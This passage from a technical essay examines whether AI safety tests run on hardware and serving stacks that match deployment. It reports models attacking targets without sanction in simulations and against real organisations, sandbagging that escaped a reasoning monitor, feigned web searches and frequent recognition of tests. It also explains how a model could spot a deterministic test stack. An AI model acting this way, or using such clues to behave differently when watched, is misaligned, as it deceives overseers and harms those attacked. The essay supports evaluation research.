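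A more sensitive method is to track a model's probabilities over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports sending the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months, and recording the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens. Because these values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, the researchers compared the average over 24 queries with the average over the next 24. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single small step of further training, and hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

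The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

The method can't distinguish new hardware from new weights or a new system prompt, as the researchers acknowledge. But most of the 37 changes were probably larger than a change of chip alone would cause. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if log probabilities had moved by more than 1.0 on average, which means that a typical token had become about 2.7 times more or less likely. In the World Cup example, changing the GPU, engine and attention kernel shifted the log probability of "yes"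 by only 0.4. Quantisation, new weights or an altered prompt seem more likely causes.

For the same reason, an endpoint with no detected change may still have moved to new machines. The researchers found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints, but a switch between two similar GPUs could easily have stayed below the detection threshold. A stable mixture of hardware would also go undetected. If 30 percent of requests always went to TPUs, the daily averages would stay the same even though individual requests ran on different chips.

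Neither audit measured safety. A tester could do so by sending the same harmful requests at the same time through two routes that offer a model under one name, and counting how often each route refuses. Repeating every request, and comparing one route with itself, would show whether a gap was larger than chance would produce. But a gap could also come from different system prompts, filters or model snapshots, as in the 2026 comparison of DeepSeek V3 endpoints. Rounding should tip some borderline requests towards refusal and others away from it, so if the same route refused in almost every disagreement, a prompt, a filter or different weights would be the more likely explanation.

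To isolate the effect of hardware, someone has to hold the weights, prompts and filters fixed and know which machine answered each request. For a closed model, only the company that runs it can do this. OpenAI already has records of which hardware handled at least some conversations. When a Codex user reports a problem, the team can trace the conversation to the exact hardware that produced it.

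## Evaluating through the production endpoint, and what it costs

Tests sent to the production endpoint run on the hardware that the public uses, so an evaluator doesn't need to know what that hardware is. But developers build production systems to serve customers and block misuse, which makes some safety tests hard or impossible to run there.

### Three ways to test in production

The simplest way to test a model on the hardware and software used in deployment is to wait until it is public and call it through the API. The test requests then use the same routing, chips, number formats, kernels and inference engine as customers' requests. This match holds only for the service tested, since the same model may run on different machines on Amazon Bedrock and on its developer's own API.

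Sending many tests at once can also change the arithmetic slightly, because it can make batches larger and, if the questions begin with the same text, lead to caching. The main drawback is that the results come too late to inform the decision to release the model.

A developer can test a model before release by loading it onto production machines under a private name that only its staff and chosen evaluators can call. The chips, number formats, kernels and engine can then match those of the public version, but the batches probably won't, because the model has no public traffic yet. The developer may also start with one cluster and add other kinds of chip at launch, which the tests would not have covered.

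Outside evaluators often get early access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with what OpenAI describes as a near-final, representative version of GPT-6 Astra. On two of those days, Apollo could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Customers can't see this reasoning, and it is unclear whether the version Apollo tested also ran on different machines from the ones that serve customers.

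A developer can match deployment most closely by mixing tests into live traffic, sending them as ordinary requests over hours or days so that each shares a batch with real requests. The nearest documented case is Anthropic's promise to run quality evaluations continuously on production systems. This method requires a model that is already live, at least for some users. Before launch, a developer could instead copy live requests to the new model and discard its replies, which engineers call shadow traffic. The copies would fill the batches realistically, but the developer would have to pay to run both models.

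| | Public API after release | Private name before release | Mixed into live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and routing | Same as for that service's customers | Same only if the model already runs on every platform | Same |
| Number format, kernels, engine | Same | Same if the software version matches | Same |
| Batches and caching | Similar, unless tests arrive in bulk | Different, with no public load | Same |
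| Safeguards | On | Developer can choose | Normally on |
| Available before release | No | Yes | Only with a partial launch or shadow traffic |

### Safeguards in the way

A tester who wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack learns little if a filter blocks the request. In a paper that Willison quotes, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it "deliberately disables developer-implemented cyber-classifiers" in its tests. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations. The Next Web reported that AISI ran these tests with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

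According to OpenAI, Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. With the classifiers on, evaluators might have had trouble distinguishing attacks that a filter had blocked from attacks that the model had never attempted.

A developer may be able to switch off a classifier for an evaluator without moving the model off the production stack. Many classifiers are separate programs that read the request or the reply, so the developer could exempt the evaluator's account from them. It isn't clear whether AISI's access worked like this.

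Some safeguards also affect tests of the model's own conduct. OpenAI added a monitor to Astra's public service that reads the model's reasoning and actions in real time and intervenes when it detects severe misbehaviour. A test through the public endpoint would therefore partly measure the monitor. OpenAI also trained Astra to support a more cautious refusal setting for users flagged as potentially high-risk. An evaluator who sends thousands of dangerous requests from one account could trigger that setting and end up testing a more cautious model than most customers use, although OpenAI doesn't report this happening.

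Testing without safeguards also carries risks. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models with internet access. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. AISI declared a security incident and contained it within about an hour of discovery.

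An evaluator can reduce this risk by isolating the agent's tools while leaving the model on the production endpoint. The serving stack produces the model's text, but the commands in that text run on another machine, which the evaluator can cut off from the internet.

### Versions that the public never gets

A released model refuses many dangerous questions even without filters. On 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical steps of making biological weapons, Astra scored 63 percent. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90 percent, above its expert baseline of 80 percent. A test of the public model would therefore leave its ability uncertain by 27 percentage points.

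Developers avoid these refusals by testing helpful-only versions. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a helpful-only version of Astra and an ordinary pre-release version. It ran its capability tests with the production classifiers off.

No public endpoint serves a helpful-only version, so it has no deployment stack to match. A developer could load one onto production machines under a private name, but a routing error, like those that misrouted Claude requests in 2025, might then expose it to customers. OpenAI also encrypts Astra's saved weights and restricts access to them, which is easier to maintain on a separate system.

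Using separate machines would matter most if the model deliberately did badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11 percent of the questions it had sandbagged, so evaluators can't rely on the chain of thought to reveal sandbagging. Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they don't show that it would sandbag on its own or that a change of hardware would prompt it to.

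### Privacy, repeatability and access

Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret, as in Google's enclave pilot, can't fully do so at a production endpoint, because the questions pass through the developer's servers and possibly its logs. OpenAI now monitors all tool-using requests in Astra's public service for misaligned behaviour, so it would also monitor an evaluator's agent tests. A contract can restrict what the developer keeps, but the evaluator would find it hard to check whether the developer complied.

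An outside tester usually can't tell which chip produced a reply. If the router sends 20 percent of requests to Trainium, about 200 of 1,000 test runs will go there, but the tester won't know which ones. A fault that occurs only on Trainium would look like an occasional failure with no obvious cause. The developer could fix this by labeling each reply with an arbitrary letter for its platform. Testers could then compare platforms without learning what they were.

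Individual runs are also hard to repeat in live traffic because the batch size keeps changing. Evaluators can measure how often a failure occurs but may not be able to reproduce a particular one.

Failure rates change over time. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, July 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked several kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. The median variation in these rates was larger within one model's deployment than between successive models. Updates to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain part of this. Even so, a test during the first week of deployment may be a poor guide to failure rates in the tenth week.

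Some tests need more than the model's reply. Public APIs don't normally return activations, which researchers use to look for signs that a model recognises a test. They may also omit summaries of the model's reasoning. AISI told OpenAI that the user API had left out up to 80 percent of them on long simulated hacking tasks. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 instead.

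A developer can record activations on its own machines, but storing them takes a lot of space. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, typical of an 8-billion-parameter model, produces about 131,000 numbers per token, or 262 kilobytes in a 16-bit format. All the activations for 180 million tokens would take up about 47 terabytes, and a frontier model would produce far more.

Recording can also alter the computation. Fast kernels often combine several operations without storing the values in between, so software that saves those values may need different kernels. One of Anthropic's bugs in 2025 appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on.

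### The token bill

Suppose an evaluator runs a long task 300 times on each of three platforms, and each run produces 200,000 output tokens. The 900 runs produce 180 million tokens, which cost $3,600 at an assumed price of $20 per million. By the detection formula, a fault that occurs in 1 percent of runs on a platform has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 300 runs.

The cost rises if the evaluator can't choose the platform. With the example fleet's shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, it takes 1,500 runs to get about 300 on the least common chip. Rare faults and small differences between platforms cost much more to detect:

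| Aim | Runs in total | Output tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| See a 1% fault on each of three platforms | 900 | 180 million | $3,600 |
| The same, when the router picks the platform | 1,500 | 300 million | $6,000 |
| See a 0.1% fault on each of three platforms | 9,000 | 1.8 billion | $36,000 |
| Tell a 4% failure rate from a 5% rate on two platforms | 13,400 | 2.7 billion | $53,600 |

These prices exclude the cost of input tokens and of grading the results. Input tokens add up because an agent may have to process a growing record of its own work at every step.

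Safety institutes already run tests on this scale. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, and made ten attempts at that limit with each of three models. Ten full attempts would use a billion tokens, more than five times the total in the $3,600 example. AISI's figures may include cheaper input tokens, so the cost may not rise in proportion.

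The price of tokens is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to testing in production. The other costs have no published prices, but a few days of work by specialists could easily exceed $3,600. A developer also wouldn't switch off its safeguards or put a helpful-only model on public machines just because the budget was larger.

### What gives a test away on the same hardware

Even on identical hardware, a model can often recognise a test from its text. OpenAI reports that in Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. The figure for GPT-5.5 at the lower of these settings was 27.7 percent. Because of Astra's high awareness and the short time for testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against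 Astra's alignment.

The test environment can contain many small clues. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some unfinished versions of Astra worked this out from an environment variable (a setting stored on the test machine) whose name included "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test, partly because of this.

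An agent that can explore its surroundings may find much more. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite some initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Simulated tools can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. In AISI's supply-chain tests, other language models generated simulated results for every command. OpenAI reports that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies. AISI doesn't yet know how far this affected Astra's actions. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the tests would be much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. Running the model on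 production hardware would not remove any of these clues.

### Replaying real conversations

One way to make the text realistic is to use real conversations, as Williams and colleagues do in a method they call deployment simulation. They take conversations from an earlier model's deployment, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then writes the next reply. The researchers use an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and a grading model to count the known kinds. They treat the resulting rates as forecasts and check them against real traffic after release.

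The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered only users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with file attachments.

The researchers also measured whether GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use by giving a separate copy of the model complete transcripts and asking it to classify each one. Other monitors searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee its work.

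| Source of GPT-5.2 transcripts | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

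The ordinary tests were easy to recognise, often from their format, such as exam-style questions or requests to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations that the model mistook for tests mostly involved users trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

The model's reasoning mentioned tests less often in simulation than in real use. A commenter in an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that the rate is lower when the simulation doesn't imitate tools because tool errors and other surprises prompt such remarks.

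### How good the forecasts were

The forecasts worked best when behaviour changed substantially between models. Williams and colleagues compared them with forecasts based on OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts from real traffic. In 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 12 times and the usual tests 7 times.

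For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation did less well against a simpler baseline, which assumed that each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. It was more accurate than the baseline for 11 of the 20, but its average score was no better. Many of the rates had barely changed, which favoured the baseline.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also not all made before release. The team registered a first set by then, later improved the simulation, and registered a second set before looking at the results.

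The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high, so the forecast made the model look safer than it was.

To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 respond again, in the simulation, to the openings of its own real conversations. The model and the kind of conversation were then the same, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation or from chance. This difference explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation's sampling pipeline differed from the one in production, a problem they say they have since fixed.

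This is the closest published case to a test stack distorting a safety measurement. The paper doesn't specify how the pipelines differed, but different chips seem an unlikely explanation. Rounding differences between chips should tip borderline replies in both directions, so they could hardly change a rate 21-fold. Calculator hacking depends on the browser tool, so it is more plausible that the pipelines handled tools differently. A test system can therefore mislead evaluators without the model recognising the test.

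### Tools and rare events

Agents are harder to simulate because an unreleased model can't safely edit live files or send real messages during a test, and replaying its work without tools would be unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only access to some network services.

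The test used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had none of this help. When the simulator had all of it, the judge picked the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, so it did little better than guessing.

The results for Astra were less reassuring. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with the production version of the software that runs its Codex agent. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. But the judge picked Astra's simulated work as real only 42.6 percent of the time. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6 percent of tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original sessions.

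Several models had produced those original sessions, so the gap may reflect Astra's habits as well as flaws in the simulation. For this reason, OpenAI considers the judge's score more informative. But the judge compares two transcripts from outside, whereas the reasoning figure comes from the model under test. Measuring Astra's awareness in its own real coding sessions would show how much the simulation adds. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, so the comparison doesn't depend on cases where a model said it suspected a test.

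Deployment simulation also tends to miss rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10 percent chance of containing at least one. Developers will still need tests that deliberately create dangerous situations, and those tests are the hardest to disguise.

### Whether hardware matters when the text gives the test away

If a model can already recognise nearly every test from its text, a hardware clue adds little. GPT-5.2's detector classified at least 98.9 percent of each group of ordinary tests as tests, and 5.38 percent of real conversations. As a rough estimate, the total variation distance between the text of the tests and that of the conversations is therefore at least 0.935. The maximum is 1, so hardware could add at most 0.065.

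The detector had an advantage, because it saw the finished transcript and was asked directly whether the transcript came from a test. A model in the middle of a task has seen less and may not be considering the question. But for most current tests, a developer would probably gain more from making the text realistic than from moving the tests to different chips.

The argument is weaker for replayed conversations, where the detector's two rates differ by only 0.26 percentage points. A better detector might find a larger difference in the text, but with a gap this small, other clues could add much more. If the text revealed nothing, the example fleet's hardware distance of 0.5 would be the whole difference between testing and deployment. The detector couldn't have picked up hardware clues, because it had access only to transcripts, not to the activations of the copy that wrote them.

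Removing the text clues doesn't make hardware easier for a model to recognise. The simulation offers some evidence that GPT-5.2 didn't recognise the hardware. The awareness tests may have used the same mismatched pipeline that Williams and colleagues blame for the GPT-5.4 errors. If so, GPT-5.2 was running on a somewhat different stack from production, yet it mentioned tests in its reasoning less often than in real use. This evidence is weak because the mismatch may not have involved the chips, and a model can notice something without writing it down.

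Developers can address both problems by replaying conversations on production machines under a private name. Outside evaluators can do something similar after release by sending openings from public conversations through the API. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9 percent of comparisons, which is better than chance. Outside evaluators can get some of the benefit without access to private conversations, but WildChat contains only chats, so it can't show how a model behaves as an agent.

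## Making two serving stacks compute the same numbers, and what it costs

Some tests can't run on production machines. A developer may not want a helpful-only model there, and an evaluator with secret questions may insist on a sealed machine. The alternative is to make the test stack compute what the production stack computes, or to show that the remaining differences don't matter.

How closely the two stacks must match depends on the purpose. For a test score to hold in deployment, their replies only need to fail equally often. To prevent the model from detecting which hardware it is running on, their activations must match as well. Engineers have mostly worked on making replies reproducible, so their results are more relevant to the first goal than the second.

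### Copying the production configuration

The most direct method is to build a second set of machines with the same chips, number format, kernels and engine version. Cankaya's results with matching A100s from two cloud hosts suggest that this can produce numbers identical to the last bit, but a developer has to match more than these components.

Automatic kernel tuning can make two serving stacks compute different numbers. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same search for the fastest settings on an A100, an L40S and an H100. The search chose the same settings on all three GPUs for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating it on a single A100 changed the choice for one shape, because two settings were almost equally fast. Different settings don't always change the result, and the outputs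 matched across GPUs for seven of the nine shapes. Still, a developer should copy the settings used in production instead of running the tuner again.

The prompt has to match too. Llama-3.2's chat template inserts the current date into the system prompt, so the model receives different text on different days. Cooper and colleagues found that this alone could make replies to up to 37.6 percent of problems differ between runs on different GPUs, which an engineer could easily blame on the hardware.

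Load is the hardest thing to copy. Without matching load, a copy that uses the same chips will still run different batch sizes. A developer could replay recorded traffic with the test prompts mixed in but, as with shadow traffic, would have to pay to run all of it.

The copy also needs every update that production gets, and a fleet that mixes GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips needs three copies. There is no published price for this, but it is probably modest for a large provider, since a test cluster can be far smaller than the fleet that serves the public.

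### Fixing the order of addition

Batch-invariant kernels give the same result for a request however many other requests share its batch, so server load doesn't change the result. Thinking Machines showed how to build them for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations in a typical language model that add up long lists of numbers.

Normalisation rescales a token's activations by their typical size, which takes one sum per token. An ordinary kernel splits these sums across cores when the batch is too small to keep every core busy. The simplest batch-invariant kernel leaves the spare cores idle instead. Small batches finish quickly anyway, so the slowdown is usually tolerable.

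In matrix multiplication, the kernel cuts the output into tiles and gives each core a tile. A 1,024-by-1,024 output with 128-by-128 tiles has only 64 tiles, which would leave 44 of an A100's 108 cores idle. An ordinary kernel would split the sums here too. For very small batches, it might also switch to a different tensor-core instruction, which can add numbers in a different order. Thinking Machines used one kernel configuration for every batch size, which made its matrix multiplication about 20 percent slower than NVIDIA's cuBLAS library.

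Attention is harder because its sums run over all the earlier tokens. During decoding, each request has only one new token, so a kernel that never split these sums could leave most of the chip idle. An ordinary kernel divides the earlier tokens evenly into as many pieces as it takes to fill the chip. It might split 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 under one load and two pieces of 500 under another.

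The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. It always divides 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. The engine also stores new tokens in the cache before the attention kernel runs, so the kernel doesn't handle cached and new tokens separately. This fixes the caching problem in the earlier example.

The engine must also cut long prompts in predictable places. In an example from LMSYS, an engine that can process up to 8,192 tokens at once receives two 6,000-token prompts. By default, SGLang would process the first prompt together with 2,192 tokens of the second, so the first prompt's length would determine where SGLang cut the second. In deterministic mode, SGLang cuts only at multiples of 2,048. It can also derive its random choices from a seed sent with the request, which makes replies repeatable at non-zero temperatures.

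With its kernels switched on, Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical replies to the Feynman request, instead of 80 different ones. But an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on one GPU took 62 percent longer to write 1,000 short replies in the faster of two deterministic versions than in ordinary vLLM (42 seconds instead of 26).

LMSYS reduced the slowdown in September 2025. With two attention kernels, SGLang's deterministic mode took 34 percent longer on average, ranging from 24 to 46 percent depending on the kernel and the length of the text. With a third kernel, which also runs on AMD chips, it took 45 to 55 percent longer. LMSYS hoped to get the slowdown below 20 percent, and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

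At that time, SGLang's mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, and it was deterministic only when a model ran on one or two GPUs. Many of the largest open models are mixture-of-experts models that need more than two GPUs. The development plan in vLLM's *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* includes work on running DeepSeek's large R1 model across eight NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs.

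### Whether the results match across chips

Batch invariance makes answers repeatable on one type of chip. Thinking Machines notes that a different GPU or software version may still give a different answer, though that answer will be just as repeatable.

Cooper and colleagues tested this with kernels that added numbers in a fixed order but used tensor cores. The A100 and the L40S matched each other on all nine matrix shapes, and neither matched the H100 on any. The H100 uses a different tensor-core instruction from the other two.

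vLLM's *batch invariance* documentation covers NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, whereas the mode earlier required an H100 or a newer NVIDIA GPU. Huawei's Ascend chips need a separate library of operations. This list of supported chips can be misleading, because a developer can switch on batch-invariant mode on all of them and still get different numbers from each.

Batch-invariant mode can also fail on a supported chip. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, a personal blog post by monishver11, describes a vLLM test that compares ordinary decoding with a faster method, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. The two methods should give the same reply. With the mode on, they did on other hardware, but not always on NVIDIA's L4. This is one bug report, but it suggests that developers should check the guarantee on each chip before relying on it.

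### Computing at higher precision

Another approach is to use higher precision, such as single precision, to make the rounding errors so small that the order of addition rarely matters. Yuan and colleagues found that batch size and the number of GPUs had large effects on scores for their 30 competition problems. In bfloat16 on two A100s, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 46.7 percent with batches of 16 and 36.7 percent with batches of 32. On four A100s with batches of 16, it scored 53.3 percent. In single precision, it scored 43.3 percent in all six combinations of batch size and GPU count they tried.

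The effect was much smaller on a set of 500 problems, where the same model's bfloat16 scores ranged from 85.4 to 88.6 percent. Generating more replies per problem also reduced the variation. When Yuan and colleagues switched to random sampling on the 30 problems, the standard deviation across the six combinations fell from 1.7 percentage points with 16 replies per problem to 0.4 points with 64.

Single precision doubles memory use and running time compared with bfloat16. Yuan and colleagues therefore developed LayerCast, which stores most of the weights in 16 bits and converts each layer's weights to 32 bits just before using them. It needs 34 percent less memory than full single precision, or about a third more than bfloat16. With LayerCast, replies diverged on fewer than 3.4 percent of problems.

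LayerCast saves memory but little time. Cooper and colleagues point out that the chip still writes a 32-bit copy of each layer's weights and reads it back, and reading weights takes most of the time during decoding.

Higher precision also can't remove divergence completely. Suppose changing GPU shifts the gap between the top two logits by Δ. The chosen token changes only if the gap was smaller than Δ and the shift narrows it. Cooper and colleagues found that the share of tokens with a gap below a small value x is about ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17. Each token therefore changes with probability of about p = ½ρΔ, and a reply of L tokens diverges with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

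The median shift between GPUs in bfloat16 was 0.063. With ρ = 0.1, p is about 0.3 percent, and a 1,000-token reply has a 96 percent chance of diverging. With LayerCast, the median shift between an H100 and the other GPUs was 0.000036, which lowers the reply's chance of diverging to about 0.2 percent. Making the errors ten times smaller makes flips ten times rarer but never eliminates them. Cooper and colleagues' more detailed version of this calculation typically predicted 1.5 times the divergence they measured.

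### Exact arithmetic on different GPUs

Cooper and colleagues' own system, ReproFuse, combines higher precision with a fixed order of addition. It uses the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units instead of tensor cores, because the ordinary units follow IEEE 754, a published standard that specifies exactly how each operation rounds. Its kernel settings depend only on the shape of the matrices. When it has to split a sum, it always splits it the same way and adds the pieces in the same order.

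ReproFuse replaces the linear layers, which multiply activations by weights and account for most of the computation. Their outputs were identical to the last bit on an A100, an L40S and an H100 for every shape tested. Cooper and colleagues also compared complete replies from three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks:

| | Ordinary bfloat16 | LayerCast | ReproFuse |
|---|---|---|---|
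| Problems where the reply differed between GPUs | 31–100% | 0–0.51% | 0–0.08% |
| Tokens with an identical top-two gap, A100 and L40S | – | 4.0% | 98.4% |
| Tokens with an identical top-two gap, compared with the H100 | – | 2.3% | 9.6% |

With ReproFuse, replies differed in only one of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, because of one token among 381,426. The attention kernel on the H100, which ReproFuse doesn't replace, caused the mismatch.

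The last row is the most relevant to whether a model could recognise its chip. On the H100, the top-two gap still differed from the other GPUs' at about 90 percent of tokens, even though the text almost always matched. The difference was about 8,000 times smaller than in bfloat16, so it would be much harder for a model to use. But at least for decoding batches of up to 64, ReproFuse also removes the noise from changing batch sizes, which could have hidden the difference. No experiment has tested whether a model could use such a faint but steady signal.

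ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. But because it avoids tensor cores, its kernels took 2.4 times as long in decoding and 5.6 times as long in prefill as the same kernels did with TF32, a reduced-precision tensor-core format.

All the GPUs came from NVIDIA, and each model ran on a single GPU. Cooper and colleagues argue that the method should work on any chip that follows the standard, but they call matching across vendors an open problem. They also describe Hawkeye, which imitates NVIDIA's tensor cores on an ordinary processor. An evaluator could in principle use Hawkeye to reproduce a production GPU's arithmetic without having the GPU, but Hawkeye is about ten times slower.

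### When only the tests are deterministic

A deterministic mode can create a difference between testing and deployment. Suppose tests and deployment run on the same A100s with the same software, so the total variation distance between their stacks is zero. If the developer switches on batch-invariant kernels only for the tests, the tests run on a stack that no customer uses, and the distance rises to 1.

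It isn't clear that a model could notice this in a single run, because it would see only one rounding pattern, and ordinary kernels might produce much the same pattern under some loads. An agent that could send requests to its own model could check far more easily by asking the same long question twice at temperature zero. On a deterministic stack, the replies always match. In Thinking Machines' test of ordinary vLLM, the most common reply appeared 78 times in 1,000, so two replies would match at most 7.8 percent of the time. At higher temperatures, a fixed seed would also reveal the test, so evaluators should change the seed with each request.

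The developer could avoid the mismatch by making production deterministic too, but at SGLang's average slowdown, a provider would need about 13,400 accelerators to do the work of 10,000. Running only the tests in deterministic mode takes little extra compute, but it creates the mismatch.

LLM-42, another system that Cooper and colleagues describe, is a compromise. It generates text with fast ordinary kernels, periodically checks the result against a deterministic calculation, and rolls back if the two disagree. Only requests that need determinism incur the overhead. But if only evaluators request it, their requests are again handled differently from everyone else's.

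For most safety tests, it seems better to run the scored test in the mode production normally uses and save the deterministic mode for investigating failures afterwards. Switching modes changes the rounding, which may prevent a particular failure from recurring, so the investigation could take several attempts.

### The same mismatch in reinforcement learning

Developers also have a reason to match stacks during training, where one engine generates the rollouts and another updates the weights. The standard update assumes that the rollouts were sampled from the probabilities the second engine computes. If the two engines compute different probabilities, the model learns from rollouts from a slightly different model.

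In the training experiment described earlier, Thinking Machines measured the disagreement between the engines with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. In the run that corrected for the mismatch, the divergence stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes. If that is an average per token, as is usual, the total variation distance between the engines' predictions averages at most √(0.001/2), or about 0.022. The run without the correction collapsed, and its divergence spiked around step 318.

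The correction, called importance weighting, adjusts how much each token counts. If the first engine gave a token a probability of 50 percent and the second gives it 48 percent, the token counts 0.96 times as much. With this correction, training ran as smoothly as with identical engines, so preventing the collapse didn't require the engines to match exactly.

Qi and colleagues propose using FP16 to reduce the mismatch with less overhead. Its rounding steps are eight times finer than bfloat16's, but its range is smaller, with a maximum of 65,504.

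In Yuan and colleagues' inference tests, FP16 delayed divergence compared with bfloat16 but did not prevent it. On the 500 mathematics problems, replies from their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model first diverged after an average of 65 tokens in bfloat16, 395 in FP16 and 1,826 in single precision. Replies still diverged on 86 percent of the problems in FP16.

LMSYS worked with the developers of slime, a training framework, to make whole training runs repeatable. Two runs on Qwen3-8B produced identical curves. This required using an older version of FlashAttention and fixing the way GPUs combine their results. The changes didn't make the rollout engine match the training engine, a goal LMSYS listed as future work.

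These results show that one developer can make two different programs agree exactly. They are weaker evidence that a test cluster and a public service can agree when they use different chips. Even if the two training engines match perfectly, both may still differ from the stack that later serves the public.

### Accepting small differences

A developer could instead leave the stacks as they are and check whether the model behaves the same on both. The calculations here use textbook statistics and are not based on any published study of serving stacks.

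Equal scores on their own are weak evidence that a model behaves the same on two stacks. If a model fails 5 of 100 runs on each stack, the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference in failure rates runs from about −5 to +5 percentage points. The true failure rate could therefore be twice as high on one stack as on the other.

An equivalence test starts from the largest difference in failure rates the developer would accept, such as one percentage point. The stacks pass only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. If both stacks have a true failure rate of p and the limit is δ, each needs about n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 1.282)²/δ² runs for an 80 percent chance of passing. For p = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is about 8,100 runs per stack. At $4 a run, the price in the earlier example of long agent tasks, testing both stacks would cost about $65,000. A limit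 of two points would cut the cost to a quarter.

Using the same prompts on both stacks can further reduce the number of prompts needed. If only 2 percent of prompts have a different outcome on the two stacks, 0.02 replaces 2p(1 − p) in the formula, and about 1,700 prompts are enough. This works best for short questions, because on long tasks the two runs diverge early and more outcomes will differ by chance.

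An equivalence test shows only that behaviour is similar on the tested prompts. If a model recognises those prompts as a test and behaves well on both stacks, the stacks will pass even if the model would treat real users differently on one of them. Replayed conversations would make the comparison more convincing than standard test questions would.

The developer could also divide the test runs among the chip types in proportion to the traffic each one serves. In the example fleet, 500 of 1,000 tests would run on GPUs, 300 on TPUs and 200 on Trainium, with the same split for each kind of prompt. This needs no special kernels or extra runs, but the developer has to know the current traffic shares and update the split as the fleet changes.

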